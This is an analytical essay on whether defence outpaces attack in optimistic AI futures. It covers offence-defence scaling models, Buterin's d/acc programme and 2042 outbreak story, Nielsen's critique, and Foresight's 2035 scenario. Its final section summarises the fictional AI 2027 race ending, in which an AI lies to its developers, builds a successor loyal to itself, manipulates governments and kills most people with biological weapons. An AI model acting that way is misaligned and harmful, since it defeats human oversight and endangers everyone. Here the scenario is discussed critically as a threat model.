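# The assumption that defence wins in optimistic AI futures

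## What it means for defence to win

Many hopeful accounts of a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that protection outpaces attack. In these accounts, AI systems help scientists make vaccines quickly, filters clean the air of shared buildings, programmers remove the flaws that hackers would exploit, and sensors detect a deliberate release of germs before many people fall ill. An author can grant that AI also helps attackers and still hold that it helps defenders more. Most of these accounts are depicted worlds, meaning futures described in a story, scenario or essay without probabilities attached, so the assumption often goes untested. It could hold for software but not for disease, or for rich countries but not for poor ones.

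The offence-defence balance compares what attackers must spend to cause a given harm with what defenders must spend to prevent it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1 in favour of defence. A field is defence-dominant when preventing the harm is cheaper than causing it, and offence-dominant when causing it is cheaper. People who say that defence wins often mean that attacks become rare or nearly harmless, which is a stronger claim and does not follow from the cost ratio alone.

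### An idea from the study of war

The concept comes from political scientists who study war between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why governments that want only to keep what they have still arm against one another. He attributed this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so they had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

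Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and on which side has the advantage. He split the second factor into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, it does better to strike or to wait. The first question governs arms races. If defence is cheaper and Germany adds to its army, France can restore its own safety with a smaller addition, Germany responds with a still smaller one, and the race slows to a stop. If attack has the advantage, neither country can make itself safer without threatening the other, and in a crisis both have a reason to strike first.

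Later scholars mostly continued to measure the balance in money. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Writers who apply the term to hacking or germ weapons keep this cost ratio, but they also use the term for how likely attacks are or how much damage they do. These measures can diverge. An attack can be cheap but rare because few people want to carry it out, and an expensive attack that happens once in a century can still kill millions.

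*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. When offence has a strong advantage, war is likely, but the wars are small and quick. The states do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily to deter attack and fight large wars when deterrence fails. If the model is right, a partial shift from a strong advantage for offence towards defence could leave both states worse off.

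### How the balance changes with scale

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that a ratio of 3 to 1 need not be a fixed property of a technology. The paper models the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. One can then fix a level of success and find the smallest A that achieves it, or fix the ratio of A to D and find how well the attacker does. Either answer can change as both budgets grow in step.

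Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a wall. A defender who walls off half a border gains little, because the attacker can go around the end, so a wall along the whole border gives far more than twice the protection. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern frontier but did not extend it to the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany's 1940 invasion plan depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had had twice as much money.

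Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability q. On average, the attacker finds 100q flaws. The defender has found and repaired a share q of those, which leaves the attacker with an average of 100q(1 − q) usable flaws.

| Chance q of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender has repaired | Flaws the attacker can still use |
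|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The number of flaws that only the attacker has found rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. An AI tool that raises both sides from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly triples the attacker's stock, and a better one that raises both to 0.9 returns it to its original level. People who fear AI-assisted hacking and people who expect AI to end hacking can therefore both be right, but about different years. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does the defender little good, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. In this model he is nearly right at q = 0.1, where the two sides' lists share only one flaw.

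The example leans on several simplifications, and most of them flatter the defender.

The assumption of equal effort is the most doubtful. If the attacker finds each of 100 flaws with probability p and the defender finds each with probability q, the attacker keeps 100p(1 − q) on average. An attacker at 0.9 has 45 usable flaws against a defender at 0.5, and 81 against a defender still at 0.1. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that lag behind in security. It argues that the scaling result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and that an attacker who spends something has the advantage at any scale over a defender who spends nothing.

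The example also assumes that repair is instant and universal. Real defenders have to write a fix, test it and get every owner to install it, and *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists slow patching, for example in hospitals, among the reasons to expect attackers to have an edge. Suppose one computer in ten never receives repairs. An attacker can use 10 flaws against such a computer at q = 0.1 and all 100 at q = 1. Better searching by both sides protects everyone else but leaves that computer with ten times as many usable flaws.

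The example also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep writing. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders come to find large majorities of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones arrive. The example assumes that the attacker and defender search independently, which is its only simplification that understates the defender's position. If both sides use the same AI model and it finds the same flaws for each, the attacker knows of fewer flaws that the defender has missed, and in the extreme case none.

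*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a more recent model in which the advantage can shift the other way, from defence to offence. In this model, AI helps the attacker both by amplifying attacks and by eroding what the defender's own AI achieves. With no defensive investment there is nothing to erode, so the defender can start out ahead. As defensive spending grows, so does the erosion, and each further unit of attack becomes more effective relative to each further unit of defence. This compares only the next unit on each side, so it does not by itself settle who ends up winning. But it means that the order "offence first, then defence" depends on the assumptions about how attack and defence interact.

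Garfinkel and Dafoe are careful not to overgeneralize their result. They find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasion, and trace it to four conditions: full protection of any one point stops an attack there; the defender can eventually protect every point; at lower spending, the attacker can still exploit some gaps; and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition that the defender can protect every point, because large numbers of interceptors get in one another's way. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through whether the attacker fires ten or a thousand, so doubling both arsenals doubles the number that reach the ship. Defence against drone swarms might behave more like the wall, if defending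 drones can fill the airspace around a target. The paper mentions pathogen attacks only in a list of cases for future work, so the 2019 result does not directly support hopes of defending against engineered disease.

### Whether the balance moves at all

One objection to this worry is that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. On the same view, death rates in war vary widely from decade to decade but show little long-run trend between the age of swords and the age of bombers. This may be because attackers also have to defend. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and a criminal gang has to protect its own computers, so a technology that helps with one job tends to matter for the other. The burden of proof would then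 be on anyone who expects AI to break the pattern.

The balance between attack and defence has shifted over military history. Castles let small garrisons hold off large armies until cannon could bring down the walls. In the First World War, as Jervis describes it, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and German generals later turned to fast armoured attack to escape that stalemate. Death rates are a poor measure of such shifts, since they depend on how often governments choose to fight and how long they persist, as well as on how much attackers stand to lose.

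In 1914, most European leaders expected the war to be short, with few losses, and to reward whoever moved first. They acted on that belief, but defence had the advantage. A government that wrongly believed defence was winning could make the opposite mistake and prepare too little.

The argument from stability applies better to states than to individuals. A lone person who releases a pathogen may have nothing to defend, so the reasoning that every attacker is also a defender does not cover the case that worries biosecurity researchers most. Past stability is also weak evidence about what happens when the number of weapons grows. Machine guns changed what a given number of soldiers could do, but Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that progress in AI and robotics also multiplies the number of searches or weapons on each side, often at little extra cost. Their models predict that this kind of growth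 changes the balance.

### One balance or many

The discussion above assumes that each field has a balance, even if the balance moves. An essay from the blog The Course Correct denies that any such single number exists. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on catastrophic risks, reposted the essay in 2026.

In the essayist's example, an invented country called Countryland would have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour, Nationplace, to seize half of Nationplace's territory, a 3 to 1 balance in favour of defence. Seizing all of it might cost Countryland no more than Nationplace would spend defending it, because Nationplace has too few people to guard everything. If Nationplace attacked instead, the balance might be 1 to 6, because Countryland is flat and exposed. Multiplying 3/1 by 1/6 gives 1/2, and a product below 1 means that both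 countries do comparatively better by attacking, even though Nationplace's defences look excellent on their own.

Countryland now builds walls, which improve its position against an attack by Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1. The product rises to 3, and both countries prefer to defend. But Stateground, on another border, has contagious biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear because they would contain the disease. They therefore make Countryland safer from Nationplace's tanks but more exposed to Stateground's biological weapons.

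From this the essayist argues against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing protective technology faster, and for more attention to alliances, investigation and the political institutions that deal with threats. The numbers are made up, and the walls have to be unusual ones that can stop an epidemic as well as an army. The essayist concedes that the problem might go away if people still crossed the border in large numbers. The essayist also claims that the older literature on war largely contradicts defensive acceleration. That claim is too strong, because Jervis thought that good defences would let peaceful states relax.

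Jervis did, however, describe another route to the same calm, in which neither side can protect itself and each deters the other. A missile shield can upset that arrangement, so the essayist has a point about great powers. The point is much weaker for a lone terrorist. The essayist accepts that it makes sense to treat one party as the defender throughout in that case, and the ordinary cost ratio then works.

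Expert reviews do not settle whether AI favours offence or defence in any field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They call the balance in cyberattack "critical but dynamic" and say its direction depends partly on who gets access to AI models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment. For example, without standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, hospitals and power companies hesitate to adopt them, while criminals do not. For biology, they cite one study that found offence already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. They also find that many measures to make societies more resilient are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

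CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more hopeful about computer security. Defenders can delay intruders and make their work harder. They could also gain more from AI than attackers do, if AI reliably takes over tasks that now overwhelm them and if they keep up as flaws are discovered faster. CSET calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". *Cybersecurity AI* tested attack and defence directly by having AI agents do both in live hacking contests. The two sides performed about equally once the defenders also had to keep their systems running.

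### Getting protection there first

If the balance depends partly on choices, people can try to shift it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce danger, above all the danger from other technologies. Because the principle concerns the order in which inventions arrive, it can be worth following even in a field where attack will always be cheaper. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before the weapon exists than after.

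Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later proposed a programme called d/acc, which stands for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and do not concentrate power.

Even if a defence is invented sooner, it still has to be put in place. Coverage is the share of people, buildings or machines that a defence protects. Deployment lag is the time between a defence becoming available and being in place. In an epidemic, both strongly affect how far the disease spreads. R0 (pronounced "R nought") is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no protection, and effective R is the same average with protections in place. The defence is succeeding when effective R is below 1, because each round of infection is then smaller than the one before.

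In the simplest model, everyone mixes evenly and a protected person neither catches the disease nor passes it on. Effective R is then R0 × (1 − coverage), so a disease with an R0 of 3 starts to shrink once coverage passes two-thirds, and one with an R0 of 10 once it passes 90%. If protection is imperfect, more people must be covered. When a measure prevents only 80% of infections, a disease with an R0 of 3 requires about 83% coverage, while for an R0 of 10 no coverage is enough, because protecting everybody still leaves effective R at 2. Unprotected people are also safer when those around them are protected, whereas an unpatched computer stays just as open to an intruder however many others are patched.

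A defence that arrives late prevents less harm. An outbreak with an effective R of 3 triples with every round of infection, so if a round takes five days, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round, fifty days after the first infection. If scientists design a vaccine in one day but factories and clinics need three months to make and deliver it, it arrives around the eighteenth round, when unchecked tripling would cause more than 380 million new cases. Real outbreaks slow down before then, as people stay at home and survivors become immune, but many of the infections the vaccine could have prevented would already have happened.

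## Two worlds that rely on defence: Buterin's 2042 pandemic and Foresight's d/acc scenario

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), written about a year after he first proposed the programme, opens with a short story about an outbreak that comes to nothing. The story is set in 2042, when the news reports a new disease that may have reached your city. Most such reports lead nowhere. Two recent diseases could have become pandemics, but wastewater monitoring (testing sewage for traces of germs) and public analysis of social media posts detected both very early, and neither spread. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%.

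Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday. A software update already lets pocket air testers recognise it from a single breath or from 15 minutes in a room. Open-source instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing yet, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they share. You have an immune condition, so the AI assistant on your own device now recommends only the restaurants and events with the safest air.

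The assistant draws on readings from many thousands of people's air testers and carbon dioxide monitors. Zero-knowledge proofs keep this data private by letting someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy does so by adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out one person. Anyone unsure whether to share their readings can have another AI assistant check the mathematical proofs that these techniques work.

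Two months later the disease is gone. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester detected the virus and stayed at home if they tested positive. Together with the filtering, that was enough to bring effective R below 1. In the story's simulations, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid if it had struck twenty years earlier.

### What the numbers require

Buterin credits filters, masks and isolation, rather than the vaccine, with ending the outbreak. The delay in deploying the vaccine therefore matters less, but the outcome depends heavily on the filters. He does not give the virus's R0 or say how much transmission the filters prevent. If people mix evenly, a protocol that fully protects the 60% who follow it cuts effective R to 40% of R0, and any further reduction needed to bring it below 1 has to come from the filters.

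| R0 | Effective R with the protocol alone | Transmission the filters must prevent to reach 1 | The same, if the protocol prevents only 80% of infections among those who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 17% | 36% |
| 10 | 4 | 75% | 81% |
| 18 | 7.2 | 86% | 89% |

If R0 is 3, the filters need to prevent only a modest share of the remaining infections, but if it is 10, they need to prevent three-quarters of them. In that case, if a quarter of the remaining infections happen where filters hardly help, such as in a shared bed, even perfect filters everywhere else would leave effective R at 1.

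An effective R just below 1 also would not make the disease disappear in two months. Suppose 1,000 people catch it in the round of infection when the protocol takes hold, and each round lasts five days. At an effective R of 0.9, about 280 people would catch it in the twelfth round after that, two months later. Getting down to a single case by then requires an effective R of about 0.56. For an R0 of 3 and a fully protective protocol, that raises the filters' share from 17% to 53%.

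"Five times worse than Covid" leaves unclear how hard the virus would be to stop. If it spread like Covid but killed five times as many of the people who caught it, it would be no harder to contain, and might be easier, because frightened people take more care. A more contagious virus would be harder to contain even if it were milder.

The story also has no attacker. The only origin Buterin hints at for the virus is a mutation in an animal disease. He had considered a deliberate attack in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, where he imagined someone releasing a "super plague" with an R0 of 18, the value in the bottom row of the table. It kills 45% of the people who catch it and has a long incubation period, so today it would reach every major city before anyone knew how to respond.

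His answer began with early detection, again through sewage and social media. He thought good analysis of public posts might have revealed Covid about a month sooner. In an outbreak that triples every five days, responding a month earlier means about 1/729 as many new cases. Buterin also wanted the monitoring tools to be open to both governments and hobbyists, so that no government could hide an outbreak in its own country.

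### Why Buterin joins defence to decentralization

The reasoning behind the story comes from Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). He holds that technology has brought enormous benefits and that delaying it does harm, but that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not steer it the right way. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he compared this to a fork in a road, where one branch leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. A bear is coming up behind, so standing still is as unsafe as running without looking.

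Buterin treats AI as a special case. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at around 10%. In 2024 he lowered it to 8% or 9%, partly because he thought AI was improving more slowly than many people had expected. He also fears that AI could let a tiny elite rule a country permanently, since software can watch people and interpret what they do without a large staff. He wants d/acc to reduce both dangers, whereas handing control of AI to one trusted body might reduce the first and increase the second.

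He divides defence into four fields:

- physical defence against large threats such as tanks
- biological defence against small ones such as germs
- cyber defence against information that anyone would call hostile, such as fraud
- information defence against contested material, such as possible misinformation

For the last of these, he likes Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write corrections to posts, because it does not rely on an official judge of truth.

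Buterin is warier of military technology, even when it helps a country under attack. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but someone who develops technology in response to one war may see a very different army use it a year later. So within physical defence he gives more attention to resilience, such as satellite internet that keeps working when cables fail, and homes or villages with their own solar power.

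Buterin links defence to decentralization by arguing that free societies do best where they are hard to conquer. Mountains helped protect Switzerland, and the sea protected trading nations such as Britain, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Technology could give more places the kind of protection that mountains provide.

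The examples support this only loosely. In the 1930s Japan was an island power whose militarist government invaded its neighbours. Britain ruled a large empire from behind its sea defences. Good defences may help a free society survive, but they also protect a government that oppresses its own people or attacks others. Defences do not always last. The Mohists of ancient China helped cities build better fortifications, which reduced the toll of invasion until attackers developed better siege methods.

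Buterin also argues that defence is safer when no single authority controls it, because the authority can itself be a source of danger. His examples come from Covid. He thinks research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, which is still disputed. He faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air, and he blames compulsory distancing and vaccination for a political backlash that could last for decades.

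A small experiment with Gitcoin Grants gave Buterin another reason to favour defence. The programme divides money among projects by quadratic funding, which takes into account the number of donors as well as the amounts they give. After a dispute about payments to social media influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's grant. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to punish harm than to reward good work. An air filter avoids this difficulty because it protects people without requiring them to agree on who is guilty.

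Buterin also considers what happens if people drop one part of d/acc. If they decentralize technology but neglect defence, they remain exposed to catastrophe, or to a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. If they build defences under central control, they depend on the central authority being trustworthy. If they try to halt progress, they lose its benefits and fall behind whoever cheats.

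Buterin found the criticism about timing most compelling. Some AI safety researchers expect AI as capable as people within about three years and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about three years after that. Filters and vaccines might not be ready in time, so these researchers want governments to slow down dangerous AI as well as speed up defence. Buterin largely accepted that defence alone might not be enough if superintelligence is close. He proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

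### Whether strong fields can make up for weak ones

Buterin classes nuclear weapons as favouring offence. But in the interview he argued that people could prevent many of the deaths from a nuclear war, because he thinks most would come from broken supply chains rather than from blasts and radiation. Villages that could generate their own electricity and grow their own food would survive better, even though nobody could stop the missiles. This suggests a broader hope that strong defences in some fields can make up for weak defences in others.

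That hope is reasonable where one protection limits the damage from several kinds of attack. A local power supply helps after a missile strike, a hacked power station or a storm. But if smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war dimmed the sun, as some climate researchers predict, solar panels and local farms would produce less.

The hope fails when an attacker can choose the weakest field. Suppose a group can attack in four ways, and defenders would stop three of them 99% of the time but the fourth only half the time. Averaged across the four, defenders would stop about 87% of attacks, but the group will choose the fourth and succeed half the time. Improving the other three defences to 99.9% would not change that. Strong fields can make up for a weak one only if they reduce the damage after an attack succeeds, or if the attacker lacks the skill or material to exploit the weak one.

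### Nielsen's reservations

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, responded in detail to Buterin's first essay soon after it appeared. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he called it "a terrific vision" and much better thought through than other visions of its kind, but he doubted that d/acc was enough.

Nielsen's main concern was what he calls recipes for ruin, which are technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once the method was known, but that nobody yet knows how to make. Humanity has often developed ways to control dangerous technologies, as when governments agreed treaties to protect the ozone layer once the danger was clear. Nielsen sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that process, and if no recipe for ruin exists he finds the programme very sensible. If one does exist, he thinks the only workable protection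 is for people not to discover it. Faster defence does not help with that, and faster science might make the discovery more likely.

Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, so Nielsen's objection does not refute d/acc. But even a perfect defence against every known threat would not prove that a society is safe, because it could still fall to a threat it had not anticipated.

Nielsen also doubts that inventors can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many governments with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but withholding it from a rival country can kill people there. The air testers in the 2042 story raise the same question, because a network that shows where a virus is could also reveal where people gather. That may be why Buterin describes the cryptography at such length.

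Nielsen's third reservation is economic. Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies have too little reason to supply it. Covid vaccine makers kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks how markets would have to change for d/acc to work.

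The liability rules that Buterin proposed in 2025 answer part of that question. He suggested holding the owners and operators of equipment responsible if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But the rules would not give a restaurant owner a reason to buy an air filter, because nobody can easily prove where a customer caught a disease.

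Nielsen also doubts that open technology spreads power. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but few people have the skill and fewer have the time, so most use what the makers give them. He is similarly sceptical of Buterin's evidence that people reject central control of AI. In nine polls on Twitter, a majority of respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to letting one group monopolise it, but Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and his followers are more likely than most people to favour decentralization.

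Nielsen wrote of attractive pictures of future cities and space stations, "Just because you can paint it doesn't mean you can live it." He suspects that many of them violate basic facts of psychology or economics. His remark applies to every depicted world. In Buterin's story, the doubtful assumption might be that 60% of people follow the protocol, or that building owners pay for the filters years before they need them.

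### Foresight's world of 2035

The second world offers an answer to Nielsen's question about who pays. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, based on interviews with experts and several rounds of comments. One imagines a d/acc future. Buterin was among that scenario's thirteen named contributors, so it is not independent of his essays, although the institute warns against reading a contributor's name as an endorsement. Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes both scenarios as plausible futures by 2035, and as starting points for criticism rather than predictions.

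In the other scenario, Tool AI, people can control powerful AI systems, which have little ability to act on their own. Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. Buterin also wants developers today to build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents.

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* website describes the d/acc world as one of local cooperation, technology that protects privacy, and systems that can withstand shocks. In this scenario, communities have microgrids, small networks of solar panels and batteries that are normally connected to the main grid but can disconnect instantly and keep running when it fails. AI software predicts demand and moves power between the main grid, community batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed cooperatives provide a minimum supply of food, while large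 farms still grow most food.

In this world people build defences because they are profitable in ordinary times. A community with a battery can buy electricity when it is cheap, sell it when it is expensive, and earn money by helping keep the grid stable. Petrini and Erkers write that the most successful projects sold services to the grid instead of trying to leave it, and that this income paid for their development. Clean indoor air might spread similarly if employers found that filters reduced colds and sick days, although the savings would be harder to measure than income from electricity.

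However, a battery that sells power to the grid may not have enough left for an outage. Suppose a household uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and has a battery of that size. If it sells 80% of the charge during the evening peak and the grid fails soon afterwards, the remaining 2 kilowatt-hours last about five hours instead of a day. The owner can keep more in reserve but then earns less, which weakens the reason for buying the battery.

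An Effective Altruism Forum reader who commented on the Foresight Institute scenario wrote that batteries are still too expensive to store several days of electricity, while cheaper methods such as pumping water uphill work best at large scale. That matters for a programme meant to provide small, local protection. The reader also called container farms with artificial light very inefficient, and expected small nuclear reactors to struggle outside remote places that now depend on imported diesel. But the reader agreed with the scenario's central economic idea, that backup power could earn money by serving the grid.

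Petrini and Erkers list tensions in their world as well as benefits. One is "resilience inequality", in which wealthy communities can afford backup systems that last for several days, while poorer regions remain exposed when the grid fails. The harm from a power failure falls mainly on the communities that lack protection, but an infectious disease can spread from them to everyone else.

Buterin's 60% could conceal this problem. If the virus has an R0 of 3 and filters everywhere prevent 30% of transmission, effective R is 2.1. If 60% of people in every district also follow a fully protective protocol, effective R falls to 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. Now suppose that rich and poor districts have equal populations, that 90% of people follow the protocol in the rich districts and 30% in the poor ones, and that people mostly mix within their own district. The city's average is still 60%, but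 effective R is 0.21 in the rich districts and 1.47 in the poor ones, where the outbreak keeps growing.

To connect its scenarios to forecasts, the institute worked with Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, to publish questions about key milestones in each scenario. It offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight best commenters. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open until 2030. The forecasts can show whether people expect the technologies to arrive, but not whether the defences would hold against an attack.

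### Five assumptions both worlds need

The two worlds differ in what they protect, but both depend on five assumptions.

1. The defence works against an adapting attacker. The virus of 2042 does not respond to the filters and testers. A person designing a weapon could look for a germ that the testers miss or that spreads by touch, and a hacker could attack the software that manages a community's batteries. Buterin considered a far more capable attacker in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system kills most people with a biological weapon.

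2. Coverage is high enough before the attack. The filters of 2042 are running before anyone hears of the virus, and the batteries of 2035 help only if their owners have bought them and left some charge in them. In 2024 Buterin himself complained that cheap measures against disease were not happening, even though he thought they would need at most $5 billion of government money.

3. Sensors warn early and people believe them. Buterin's city-dwellers have learned to shrug off most reports of new diseases, yet enough of them act when a tester beeps. If the testers often gave false alarms, people might learn to ignore those too. A microgrid has a similar task, since it has to recognise a real failure at once in order to disconnect in time.

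4. Defenders have AI about as good as the attackers'. Buterin gave a reason to doubt this in the 80,000 Hours interview. If every AI system improves at the same exponential rate, a system twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If the rate itself rises with capability, the leader pulls further ahead, and a single breakthrough could let it overtake everyone. Nielsen also doubts that several AI systems would stay evenly matched, because markets for information so often have one dominant winner.

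5. No single party can switch the defences off. The assistant in the 2042 story runs on its owner's device partly for this reason. But Buterin also floated a safeguard that could work against it, in which industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Any one of the three could halt them all by refusing to sign, including chips that defenders were using to design vaccines or find software flaws.

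## The dispute over the bioweapon in AI 2027

The virus in Buterin's 2042 story does not plan. In July 2025 he defended his hopes against a much harder case, an AI system far cleverer than any person that already runs much of the world. The case comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published it in April 2025 through Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project. It has a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, and a "race" ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone.

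### How the race ending unfolds

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the best AI in the world. In 2027 its researchers discover that their newest system, Agent-4, has lied to them about research that could have exposed its aims. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. But a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only a few months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

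Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Officials come to depend on its advice, and people who warn against it lose credibility when no disaster follows. The AI Futures Project notes that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI systems run new factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the two AI systems design Consensus-1 themselves, and it inherits their aims.

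Consensus-1 waits until it is very likely to win. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expanding factories, it releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die, and drones kill the survivors. The AI Futures Project places the loss of control about two and a half years earlier, describing December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

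### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He thought this was inconsistent with a story in which medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He expects such powerful AI to arrive later than 2027, but he did not argue about the dates.

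He pointed to technologies already in development, including the air filters and personal testers of his 2042 story and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air. Other instruments could detect new viruses, which ordinary PCR tests miss because they target only known genetic sequences. New treatments could also strengthen the immune system's resistance to infections in general.

Buterin suggested that cleaner air might cut transmission 4-fold, immediate warnings 3-fold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold cut, near the top of the 10- to 20-fold range he gave. He thought such a cut would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The figures are rough guesses, though he added that technology could do far better.

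### What an 18-fold cut requires

An 18-fold cut applies only where people have the protections. Suppose the protections cover a share c of the settings in which people infect one another, and cut transmission k-fold there. The uncovered settings pass on the disease as before, which contributes 1 − c. The covered settings contribute c/k. Adding the two and multiplying by R0 gives:

effective R = R0 × (1 − c(1 − 1/k))

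This formula is simplified for illustration, and neither Buterin nor his critics proposed it. It assumes that people mix evenly and that all the protections arrive together in the same places. The table shows the coverage needed to bring effective R down to 1 with all of Buterin's measures and with one of them missing.

| Measures in place | Cut in transmission | Coverage needed for R0 = 3 | For R0 = 10 | For R0 = 15 |
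|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18-fold | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| No boost to immunity | 12-fold | 73% | 98% | No coverage is enough |
| No personal warnings | 6-fold | 80% | No coverage is enough | No coverage is enough |
| No cleaner air | 4.5-fold | 86% | No coverage is enough | No coverage is enough |

Buterin's argument is fairly robust for a disease with an R0 of 3, because people could do without any one of the three measures and still stop the outbreak with coverage below 90%. For an R0 of 15, they would need all three almost everywhere. At 90% coverage, the effective R would still be 2.25, so each round of infections would be more than twice as large as the last.

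Buterin's claim about measles also depends on which end of his range is right. Researchers usually put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, so a 20-fold cut everywhere would bring it below 1, but a 10-fold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. Vaccines already protect against measles for most people in many countries, but nobody would have a vaccine ready for a newly designed germ.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that each measure prevents infections the others would have missed. Suppose 75% of infections happen in public buildings and the rest at home. Perfect filters in public buildings would then cut transmission 4-fold. Without filters, warnings that persuaded most infected people to stay away from those buildings could cut it 3-fold. But if warned people still infected their families, perfect filters and warnings together would cut transmission only 4-fold, not 12-fold. Stronger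 immunity would raise the total to 6-fold.

On the other hand, the protections might not all arrive in the same places, which would help. If each measure independently reached a random 70% of settings, few settings would have no protection. For a disease with an R0 of 3, effective R would be about 0.58, compared with 1.02 if the same 70% of settings had every measure and the rest had none.

An effective R below 1 also does not undo the infections that the attacker causes directly. An 18-fold cut in transmission everywhere would reduce an R0 of 15 to an effective R of 0.83, and each person infected at the start would still lead to about six cases in total. An attacker who strikes many cities at once can therefore do great harm even when the disease cannot sustain itself.

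### Three conditions for a successful defence

Buterin did not claim that filters and tests would be enough by themselves. He named three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
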